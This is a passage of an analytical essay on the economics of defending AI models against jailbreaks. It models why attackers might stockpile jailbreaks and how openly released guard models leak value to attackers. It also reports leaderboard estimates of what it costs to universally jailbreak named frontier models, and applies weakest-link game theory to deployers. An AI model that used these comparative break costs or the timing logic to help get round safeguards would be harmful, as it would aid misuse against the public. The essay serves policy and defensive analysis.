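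Attackers who expect repairs have a reason to hold back. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out the argument in a simple model. An attacker can use a jailbreak now or wait Δ months. The chance that it still works halves every h months. Meanwhile AI models become more capable, so a working jailbreak becomes more useful, gaining one unit of value every τ months. If its value today is 1, the expected value of waiting is

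U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest when the attacker waits

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

months, or not at all if the result is negative. The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, the time in which the length of task that AI models can complete has recently doubled, according to the research organisation METR. With that value, waiting pays only if the half-life h is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value, compared with 1 for using it now |
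|---|---|---|
| 3 months or less | Hardly any | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 7.8 |

The table includes a five-year row because the essay compares jailbreaks with secret software flaws, which by one estimate last a median of about five years before somebody discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks may not last nearly as long. At a half-life of six months, waiting raises the expected value by only a fifth, and an attacker who was impatient or feared arrest might reasonably decide not to wait.

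The essay describes it as "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence of this. In the model, the value of misuse also rises at a constant rate, although it could level off or accelerate. If the argument is right, attackers do not share their best jailbreaks, and tests based on public attacks overstate the strength of safeguards.

Sharing a jailbreak also changes when it is best to use it. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months while one person keeps it secret, and two months once it is public. If the finder kept it secret, they would do best to wait about a year before using it. Once it is public, everyone who has it does best to use it at once, and their use gets it fixed sooner.

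## What happens when attackers can use the defence too?

Openly releasing a guard model gives attackers the same free access as deployers, so people who want to jailbreak a chatbot may be able to download the guard that protects it. In Morsky and Vural's model, by contrast, the immune cells gain nothing from the tumour's growth substance.

An attacker can run a downloaded guard unmonitored on a private computer. But someone who experiments on a commercial chatbot leaves a record, and the company can look for suspicious patterns and close the account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this kind of control and monitoring makes flaws harder to find using closed models alone.

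### How leakage changes the best mix

Leakage, written L, is the share of a defence's value that attackers cancel by using or studying it. Suppose a guard blocks 90% of harmful attempts by people who have never seen it, but only 30% by people who have studied it. If the second group makes 15% of the attempts, the guard blocks 81% overall. It has lost a tenth of its value, so L is 0.1. Counting attempts may understate the loss, because the people who study a guard may also be the most dangerous. If they account for half of the potential harm, the guard prevents 60% of the harm instead of 90%, and L is 0.33.

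In the tumour model, α sets the size of the public good's benefit. Replacing α with α(1 − L) makes the average growth rate

r(p) = β + α(1 − L)p/(K + p) − cp

and growth is now fastest at a contributor share of

p = √(α(1 − L)K/c) − K

This extension is an illustration, not a published result. With Morsky and Vural's values for the other quantities, it gives these figures:

| Leakage L | Best contributor share | Average growth at that share | Average growth if every cell contributes |
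|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1.89 | 1.69 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 1.78 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| 0.69 | 0% | 1.64 | 1.09 |

A population that makes no public good grows at 1.64. At the best mix, the good adds 0.25 to that rate when there is no leakage, 0.15 when L is 0.2 and only 0.03 when L is 0.5. Losing a fifth of the benefit removes about two-fifths of the gain, and losing half removes nearly nine-tenths, because contributors still give up just as much to make a good that now does less.

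The contributor share falls because leakage makes the defence less worthwhile for the group, not because free-riders do more for the group than before. The group therefore gains by producing less of the defence, and by producing none when L is above about 0.69. This is also why the best mix outperforms full contribution by more when L is 0.5 (0.41) than when there is no leakage (0.20).

Contributors alone do worse than a population with no public good once leakage (L) passes 0.0625. That limit is low because the published cost of contributing uses up most of the good's benefit even without leakage. If contributing cost half as much, the limit would be 0.53, and the best share at a leakage of 0.5 would be 39%, the same as in the original model. Lower-cost defences can therefore withstand much more leakage. A company that needed a guard anyway may spend little extra to publish it, but publishing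 also exposes its product to anyone who studies the guard.

Using a single fixed value of L is a simplification, because attackers need time to study a new guard and repairs may later restore some of its value. L could exceed 1 if what attackers learn from one guard also helps them against other defences. Defenders as a whole would then be worse off than if nobody had made the guard.

### Why ciphers can be public

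Military cryptographers faced a similar problem. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should not have to be secret, and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used."

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it a little safer, because attackers must first work out how it operates. But relying on secrecy as the main protection is dangerous, because it gives a false sense of security and keeps out people who might have found the flaws. Following Kerckhoffs's principle therefore means designing a system that would remain secure if disclosed, whether or not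 anyone ever discloses it.

Guard models fit Kerckhoffs's principle badly because they have no key to keep secret. A guard's ability to tell harmful content from harmless content lies in its weights, which an open release makes public. A deployer can keep its written policy private, but an attacker can guess most of what a sensible policy forbids. To meet the principle, a guard would have to stop attackers who hold a complete copy of it, which is much harder than stopping those who have never seen it.

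Hall and colleagues also point to a problem that they think has no good parallel in computer security. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Many AI systems, including guardrails, depend on measures that stand in for what their designers want, and publishing such a measure makes it easier to game. For example, a deployer uses a guard's verdict as a measure of whether a message is dangerous, but an attacker only needs the verdict to be wrong.

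Even so, Hall and colleagues favour transparency, largely because outside scrutiny finds flaws, which programmers call the "many eyes" argument. They report two reservations about this argument. The security expert Bruce Schneier has noted that open code is safer only if people actually study it and developers fix it promptly. Another critic argues that people who benefit from open software lack a matching incentive to improve it. A deployer free-rides in this way when it downloads a guard but never tests it or reports a fault. It adds nothing to the scrutiny, while an attacker has a strong incentive to study the guard closely.

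### When openness helps both sides equally

The computer scientist Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under certain conditions, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally.

His argument starts from a standard result about software testing. If programmers test a large system for t hours and fix the flaws they find, the remaining flaws cause failures at a rate of about Q/t, where Q depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time therefore halves the failure rate. Suppose that hiding the code makes each flaw take λ times as long to find. This slows attackers, but if the testers could not see the code either, they found and fixed fewer flaws, and the two effects cancel.

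Suppose that λ in Anderson's formula is 5 and that testers who could not see the code worked for 10,000 hours. They achieved as much as 2,000 hours of open testing would have, so an attacker who can see the code finds flaws at a rate of Q/2,000. An attacker who cannot see it works a fifth as fast and finds flaws at a rate of Q/10,000, the same as in a fully open system.

| | Attackers can see inside | Attackers cannot see inside |
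|---|---|---|
| Testers could see inside | Q/10,000 | Q/50,000 |
| Testers could not see inside | Q/2,000 | Q/10,000 |

The rate is lowest when a developer tests its guard with full access and then keeps it closed. Publishing that guard would make it five times easier to break. Anderson expected this advantage to fade in commercial software, because thousands of outside users soon do far more testing than the company's own staff. That depends on outsiders reporting what they find, and people who discover jailbreaks may prefer to keep them to themselves. The rate is highest when a developer tests its guard only from the outside and then publishes it, so a developer that intends to release a guard should first attack it with the same access a downloader will have.

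In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson says the result assumes that flaws are numerous and independent of one another, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them at once. Real systems depart from these assumptions, so he presents the theorem as a way to identify what matters in a particular case. He also cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. Nobody knows whether a similar figure applies to guard models.

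A guard probably does have many flaws, because it must judge an almost endless variety of messages. But the flaws probably aren't independent, because they come from the same training, so one discovery may lead quickly to others. Anderson describes how this happened to the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years hardly anyone outside the payment industry looked at them, which postponed attacks but didn't make the processors any stronger. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

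Attackers do not search at random either, and they need to find only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which turns up once per billion hours of searching on average. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find roughly a thousand, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the one the attacker found is about one in a thousand.

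Immediate repair is the least realistic assumption for guard models. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but the developer of a guard may have to retrain it, check that the new version does not block more harmless requests, and persuade deployers to switch. Even ordinary software can be slow to repair. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software only on the eighth report. When he was writing, most network attacks exploited flaws that already had a fix, which many users had not installed.

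Anderson also reports a more troubling argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that publishing a flaw could do more harm than good if the program has a great many independent flaws. Fixing one then makes the program hardly any safer, but announcing it makes every unrepaired copy easy to attack. Deployers that keep using an old copy of an open guard are in the same position as users of those unrepaired copies.

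### When a release helps attackers more

The law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, approaches the problem by asking how much a disclosure helps each side. He names four situations:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

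Armies keep the details of their defences secret because the enemy would learn from them and their own side would not. Supporters of open-source software assume that attackers will learn little from published code and that many programmers will improve it. A published guard seems closest to information sharing, because it offers a lot to both attackers and defenders. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the same tension in detailed accounts of safeguards, which help outside evaluators find gaps but could also help adversaries design better attacks.

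Swire finds that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can order them to adopt a defence, and there is no good way to inform them without also informing attackers. There are many AI deployers, and nobody can order them all to adopt a defence. The third condition is less clearly met, because some forms of restricted sharing may let developers inform deployers without informing attackers.

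Swire explains in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a post to a security mailing list, why secrecy often protects computers less well than it protects military bases. Computer attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. People who jailbreak chatbots can do the same. A company can limit their attempts on a closed chatbot, but it cannot limit how often they practise on a guard they have downloaded.

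Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes a draft by Swire that also uses a quantity called L, but his L is how much an attacker learns from each attack. If attackers already learn a great deal by probing a closed system, keeping it closed protects little, and releasing it gives them less new information. Swire ranks his L only as high or low, so his model can help a developer think through a release but cannot quantify leakage.

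Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing rules from computer security. They focus on research that people could misuse, such as programs that generate fake news, but their framework also applies to defences. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether attackers can use it, whether a good countermeasure exists and how easily that countermeasure would spread. Software does well on the last two counts because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically.

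Door locks are hard to fix once a flaw is public. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. An open guard is easier to fix because its developer can post a new version online for everyone at once, but each deployer has to decide to install it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

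Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publication helps some attackers much more than others. The most capable would have made the discovery themselves, and the least capable cannot use it. Those who gain most are in between, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone". What a developer releases affects who falls into this zone. A paper with no code is useful mainly to experts, while trained weights are especially useful to people who could not afford to train a model. Among defenders, too, a small company that cannot train its own guard gains most from free weights. The kind of release that most helps free-riding deployers therefore also most helps attackers with some skill and little money.

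Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a developer considering a release ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. For guard models, that means comparing a world in which deployers share open guards with one in which each must build or buy its own, or go without. A developer might argue that several good guards are already public, so one more will teach attackers very little. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this way of reasoning because every developer could use it to justify its own release.

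### The dispute over OpenAI's guard models

Researchers disagreed along similar lines when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, told Nolan that the release could "help attackers as well as defenders" and would make it easier to find ways around such safeguards. Nolan adds that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, though researchers do not fully understand why. Attackers who study an open guard could therefore harm companies that never used it.

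Mavroudis, of the Alan Turing Institute, accepted that openness might cause "some kind of short-term pain" but expected it to produce stronger defences in the long term. He also thought OpenAI probably saw little risk to its own models, because it has other safeguards and teams that keep testing them. A small business that relies only on the free guard does not have that backup.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that secrecy would achieve little because determined attackers succeed anyway. He said his group had recently stumbled on a method that defeated all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Since nothing was stopping determined attackers, he thought it useful to give developers open tools that would stop less determined ones.

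Anderson's model supports the first half of Mavroudis's forecast more clearly than the second. In that model, letting outsiders see the code makes a product less reliable at first. After the vendor has repaired many more flaws, its reliability returns to the level it would have reached with closed code. A guard ends up stronger than it would have been if kept private only if something favours the defenders, such as a large group of outside testers who report what they find.

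Trager's argument is strongest for the two ends of Shevlane and Dafoe's range, because expert attackers do not need the published guard and casual ones would not know how to use it. It applies less to the people in between, and none of the three researchers estimated how many of them there are or how much harm they could do.

The argument also depends on how weak the existing defences are. If a closed guard resists attack for only 10 minutes, publishing it sacrifices very little protection. But if a copy of Anthropic's classifiers had let testers find a universal jailbreak in 20 hours instead of 100, publishing them would have removed most of their protection. So Trager's reasoning supports releasing ordinary guards that stop casual misuse much more than it supports releasing the strongest defences. Anthropic's decision not to release its classifiers' weights is consistent with this.

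### Evidence from closed models, image classifiers and virus scanners

Outsiders have often broken closed defences, so secrecy is not enough. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that outside testers could cheaply jailbreak two closed frontier models while two others resisted, and they concluded that publicly described defences could have prevented these failures. The makers of the weaker models had not made full use of freely available knowledge. However, all four models were closed, so the comparison cannot show whether publishing the two stronger models' safeguards would have weakened them.

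*SoK* (2025) compares closed and open models under the same attacks, none of which needed access to the weights. The attacks produced newly harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups, 20.4% for closed models and 21.2% for open ones. Closed models had a better record overall, but before any attack they had also complied with only 10.3% of harmful requests, compared with 36.0% for open models. The result suggests that open models are not inherently easier to jailbreak when the attacker doesn't use their weights. It does not measure the advantage that matters for leakage, because a real attacker could use the open weights too.

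Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, come closer to measuring what an attacker gains from knowing about a defence. They ran nine attacks in a study of 181 image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Only some of the classifiers had been trained to resist manipulation. The attackers had to prepare without access to their target, so they could only guess whether its owner had protected it.

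Attackers gained from correctly guessing whether a classifier was protected, but the size of the gain varied widely. Against unprotected classifiers, a correct guess reduced accuracy by a further 49 percentage points on one collection of images and 25 on another. Against protected classifiers, the advantage was at least 4.6 points on the first collection and 1.7 on the second. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a provider can sometimes gain by concealing whether it has a defence, and that mixing defences can add to the benefit.

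The smaller figures are the better guide to guard models, since developers train guards to resist attack. They show that even one fact about a defence can help an attacker. But a published guard reveals much more than its existence, and classifying images differs from judging conversations, so the study does not provide a value of L for guards. Measuring L would require two equally skilled teams to attack the same guard, with only one team having a copy of it.

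Spam filters and virus scanners are older defences that attackers can often obtain and study. *Open, closed source security about equal?* (2002) reports that Jim Allchin, then Microsoft's senior vice president for Windows, told a court that opening the Windows code would undermine security, partly because virus writers would benefit from knowing how antivirus mechanisms work. This was a prediction, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in keeping its code closed. Scanners also have an advantage over downloaded guards because their makers routinely update installed copies, so what an attacker learns can soon go out of date.

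Shevlane and Dafoe describe a closer parallel from AI. The team that built Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. The team found that someone with the detector could use it to produce articles that were harder to detect, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Retraining the detector on many of the new articles largely solved the problem.

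## Does each deployer that borrows a defence make the others safer?

A guard that attackers can study may still be worth publishing if every deployer that borrows it makes the others safer. In the tumour model, free-riding cells help the others because more cells wear down the immune system. Another AI deployer has no such obvious benefit for the others, and it gives attackers one more model to try. A person who wants help building a weapon needs only one model that will help. Whether borrowers make anyone else safer depends on how deployers' separate efforts combine.

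### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), uses city walls to illustrate three ways efforts can combine. In the total-effort case, the strength of a single wall depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, the wall's height varies and the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point. In the best-effort case, which Varian calls "best shot", the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

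Each participant in Varian's model weighs the cost of effort against the value of keeping the system secure. Suppose a secure system is worth 10 to company A and 4 to company B, and each unit of effort costs either company 1. The chance that the system stays secure is 1 − e^(−F), where F is the sum of their efforts, the smaller effort or the larger one, depending on the case. Each extra unit of F removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. A company stops adding effort when another unit would cost more than it gains, which happens once the chance of failure has fallen to the cost of a unit divided by the value of a secure system to that company. On its own, A would stop at 90% security and B at 75%.

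| How efforts combine | Who makes an effort | Chance of staying secure |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A alone | 90% |
| Weakest link | Both, up to the level B prefers | 75% |
| Best effort | One company, A in Varian's account | 90% |

Under total effort, A makes all the effort and B free-rides. In the weakest-link case, A gains nothing by going beyond B's level, so the company that cares least relative to its costs determines the security of both. They could stay at a lower level, each waiting for the other, but Varian treats 75% as the likely outcome because both prefer it to anything lower. Under best effort, only one company makes any effort. With these numbers it could even be B, because if B has already reached 75%, A does better by accepting that than by reaching 90% itself.

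All three cases arise in defending AI models. Building a guard is close to best effort, because ten mediocre guards do not add up to a good one and a deployer can take the best available. Testing it for faults is closer to total effort, because each tester may notice something the others missed. Installing it becomes a weakest-link problem when an attacker needs only one capable model. A company can therefore rely on others to build the guard without weakening anyone, but it has to install the guard itself.

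In the weakest-link case, a free guard can help a great deal if it reaches the company that limits the system's security, which here is B. If the guard halves B's cost of effort, B will raise its security to 87.5% and A will match it. If it halves A's cost instead, A would prefer 95%, but the system stays at 75% because B has not raised its security.

Having more deployers is a disadvantage here. Varian finds that when costs differ, adding participants makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both a company that can do the work cheaply and one that finds it expensive. If each deployer independently has a 95% chance of being well defended, the chance that all are well defended is 60% for ten deployers and 8% for fifty.

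Varian also considers an attacker whose effort cancels the defender's. The attacker gives up if the defender's cost, relative to what the defender could lose, is lower than the attacker's cost relative to what the attacker could gain. If it is higher, the defender has to put in as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A free guard lowers the defender's cost, which could be enough to make the attacker give up. But Varian's attacker has only one system to break, while people who want to misuse AI can choose among many.

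### The lowest price on offer

An attacker who can choose between models will target the one that costs least to jailbreak. If three equally capable models cost $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to jailbreak, the attacker will target the $100 one.

| Change | The three breaking costs | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100, $1,000, $10,000 | $100 |
| The strongest model becomes ten times harder to break | $100, $1,000, $100,000 | $100 |
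| The weakest model gets a modest borrowed guard | $600, $1,000, $10,000 | $600 |
| The weakest model gets defences as good as the strongest model's | $10,000, $1,000, $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Both weaker models get a good borrowed guard | $5,000, $5,000, $10,000 | $5,000 |

A modest guard on the weakest model protects the group more than a large improvement to the strongest one. But strengthening the weakest model further soon stops helping, because the next-weakest model becomes the easiest target.

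The example assumes that the attacker knows how hard each model is to break and that any of the models can help with the task. A model that is easy to break but too weak to help doesn't make the task easier for the attacker.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated such prices for real models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues tested the leading models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

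The team had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per field and kept only those that worked on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per field, with the same pass mark, and ran those that passed on the full set. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a field.

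| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, estimates that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,000 to break the strongest models, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. The strongest models therefore cost at least 240 times as much to break as the weakest. For cyber requests alone, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 fell to $24.

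On these figures, SpaceXAI could raise the lowest price among the four from $58 to $278 by matching Gemini, while improving Claude or GPT would not raise it. The weakest link can also differ by field. Expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields they produced about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

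These prices are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against strong defences but cost more. The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified in a sample, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher. A higher price does more to stop people who are curious, impatient or short of money than someone planning mass murder, who might well be willing to spend $14,000.

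The ranking may already have changed, because FAR.AI planned to update it as new models appeared and several have come out since July. For example, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security company's index that uses different tests, lists Grok 4.7 third.

FAR.AI did not test any model both with and without a borrowed defence, so the leaderboard does not measure the effect of borrowing. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement. A company that copies the published methods can skip some of that work, but probably not all of it.

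Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of common attacks that a leading model should withstand. Such a standard matters in Varian's weakest-link case. In the earlier example, the two companies together would do best at 86% security, but B prefers to stop at 75%. Varian shows that making companies pay for failures is not enough in general to correct this. A negligence rule can work because it makes a company pay only if its effort fell below a set level. This gives B a reason to reach that level and A a reason to match it.

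### Open-weight models limit the floor

Borrowed guards cannot raise the lowest price for an attacker above the cost of running a capable open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it was almost seven months behind. Through most of 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months.

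Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for a closed model of similar ability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks the non-profit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test.

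Guards on closed models therefore mainly keep attackers from abilities that open-weight models do not yet have. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. An attacker who gives up on a closed model and uses Kimi K3 instead gets noticeably less help. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

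The developer that cares least about misuse can lower this floor for everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

How much a borrowed guard helps others depends on which model it protects. If a small firm puts Shieldstral in front of an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model and run it without Shieldstral. The guard may still stop casual misuse by people who lack the hardware or skill to do that. If the firm rents a closed model whose developer already screens requests, the guard adds another layer, but the attacker can try a different customer of the same developer. A borrowed defence helps others most when it protects a leading closed model that is currently easy to break. The companies that own such models are large and could afford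 to build their own defences, unlike the small businesses people usually have in mind when they praise free safety tools.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

Turning an attacker away from one model may send them to another, which criminologists call displacement. FAR.AI's leaderboard announcement assumes that attackers will try several models until they find one that works, give up or attract enough attention to get caught.

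There is little direct evidence of displacement between AI models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. This is consistent with displacement, but the attackers may have chosen those models for their price without trying a guarded one first. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to AI pushes people towards unsupervised channels. The evidence, which includes smuggled computer chips and employees' use of banned AI tools, shows that restrictions can divert demand, but not how often a failed jailbreak leads to a successful one elsewhere.

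Displacement also changes what a deployer gains from defending itself. In a weakest-link game, one failure hurts everyone. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, also study a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker hits only the least protected participant and the rest escape. A company in this game wants to be slightly safer than its rivals, and it benefits if one of them stays exposed. *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011) finds that the incentives become especially perverse, and the defences very ineffective, when a participant has little to lose.

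AI misuse can resemble either game, depending on who is harmed. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help with a cyberattack, the scandal or lawsuit falls mainly on the company whose chatbot helped, so for the companies misuse resembles the weakest-target game. But the victims of the cyberattack may have no connection to that company, so for the public it is a weakest-link game. A company that defends itself just well enough to send attackers to a rival has not made the public any safer.

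### Why deployers do not shield one another like vaccinated people

Even if 90% of deployers have a guard that works, a determined attacker is almost unaffected, because an attacker can choose targets and go to another deployer after a refusal. An attacker who tries ten at random still has about a 65% chance of finding one without a working guard, and an attacker who knows which deployers are unguarded needs only one attempt. Herd immunity, by contrast, protects even unvaccinated people once about 90% of the population is immune, because a virus reaches whoever happens to be nearby and gets no further in a person who is immune.

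Guarded deployers can shield others if each failed attempt carries a risk for the attacker. Suppose one deployer in a group has no guard, the attacker tries the group in random order, and each attempt on a guarded deployer has a 5% chance of getting the attacker caught. With ten deployers, the attacker is caught before reaching the unguarded one about 20% of the time. With twenty, this rises to 36%. This resembles the tumour's strength in numbers, since each guarded deployer makes the search slightly riskier for the attacker.

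This effect is fragile, though. Being caught has to lead to more than a closed account, because the same person can open another one at a different company. Attackers also no longer need to search once they tell one another which models are easy to break. A public ranking of safeguards gives them the same information, although it also pressures the lowest-ranked companies to improve.

### When everyone uses the same guard

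If many deployers install the same guard, a jailbreak that defeats it may work on all of them. Suppose a new jailbreak has a 10% chance of defeating any particular guard, and ten deployers have no other protection.

| | Ten unrelated guards | One shared guard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the jailbreak works on at least one deployer | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that it works on all ten | One in ten billion | 10% |
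| Average number of deployers it works on | 1 | 1 |

A shared guard is harder to beat for an attacker who needs to break only one model, because it leaves one guard to try instead of ten. But when it fails, it fails in every product, and customers have no protected service to move to while the developer repairs it. A guard that protects ten products is also a more attractive target, and attackers can practise on a downloaded copy. Both would push its chance of failure above 10%, but in this example that chance would have to reach 65% before a single success became easier against the shared guard than against ten separate ones.

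Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes, because companies that build their defences separately can still share weaknesses. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques made attacks more successful on both Grok and Gemini in every field they tested, while the effect of others varied with the model and the field. Different guards are therefore less independent than the table suggests.

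Timm and colleagues recommend filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but advise against relying on text filters alone. They also suggest training the model to keep to its developer's instructions and monitoring its reasoning and internal calculations. A downloaded guard usually supplies only the filters, and a deployer that rents a closed model may have no access to the other defences.

A borrowed guard can make a deployer less safe if it leads the deployer to neglect its own measures. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable, because the people responsible for each part count on the others. Suppose a deployer's own measures stop 90% of harmful attempts and a borrowed guard stops 60% of those that get through. Together they stop 96%. But if the deployer then neglects its own measures until they stop only 70%, the combined figure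 falls to 88%, which is below the 90% it stopped before borrowing the guard.

### Does free-riding dry up the supply?

In the tumour model, free-riders eventually replace the contributors because a contributing cell always grows more slowly than the free-riders beside it. Companies that publish guards do not face the same pressure, since they may lose very little when others use a guard they built for their own product.

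Varian's total-effort case suggests that extra free-riders do not reduce the total effort put into a shared defence, but they widen the gap between that effort and the level that would be best for the group. With identical participants, the total is the same however many there are, because whoever does the work stops when more effort is no longer worthwhile for them. If a secure system is worth 10 to each company and a unit of effort costs 1, they stop at 90% security whether there are two of them or ten. The best level for ten companies together would be 99%.

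Something similar happened to OpenSSL, free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had exposed private data from the memory of web servers for about two years. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote afterwards that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time. It also earned money from contracts, but these often paid for features that particular customers wanted rather than a general search for flaws. After Heartbleed, about a dozen large technology companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to support OpenSSL and other neglected projects.

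People wrote and maintained OpenSSL despite free-riding, but free-riding left too little money for the dull work of checking the code, and the largest beneficiaries paid more only after a disaster. One case cannot show how common this is, and open guard models differ because wealthy companies back many of them. Those companies have good reason to release a guard, because they gain publicity and feedback, but less reason to keep testing and retraining it once their own products use a better one.

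### The free-rider that installs nothing

Two companies that contribute nothing to the shared supply of defences can affect everyone else quite differently. One might download a good guard, write a careful policy for it, keep it up to date and watch for failures. The other might offer a capable model with little protection and rely on the rest of the industry to deter attackers.

Only a company that installs the guard resembles a free-riding tumour cell, which takes up the growth substance and multiplies, making the tumour larger. A company that installs nothing leaves attackers a target they can reach without facing its rivals' defences, however good those are.

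Even a careful borrower helps less than a free-riding cell can. If it would otherwise have run a capable model without a guard, borrowing one raises the least effort an attacker needs to break a model, provided that no other model is just as easy to break. If it would otherwise have stayed out of the market, its arrival cannot raise that minimum, because adding a model never makes the existing ones harder to break. At best, the borrower leaves the minimum unchanged, makes an attacker's search a little riskier and perhaps reports a fault that helps the guard's other users.

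Contributing to a shared defence doesn't guarantee good protection either. Google has published guard models, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second-cheapest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested. Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. An attacker choosing between those two models would care how well each company had protected its own product, regardless of what it had released.

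## Can defenders share a defence without giving it to attackers?

A developer can help other companies without publishing its whole guard. It can publish only the method, share the guard with companies it trusts, or run it for other companies. Each option lets deployers benefit from work they did not pay for and keeps at least part of the guard from attackers, but each also leaves some deployers out.

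### Publishing the method but not the guard

Anthropic, for example, has published most of the method behind its Constitutional Classifiers but not the weights, so attackers have to test their ideas on the live service.

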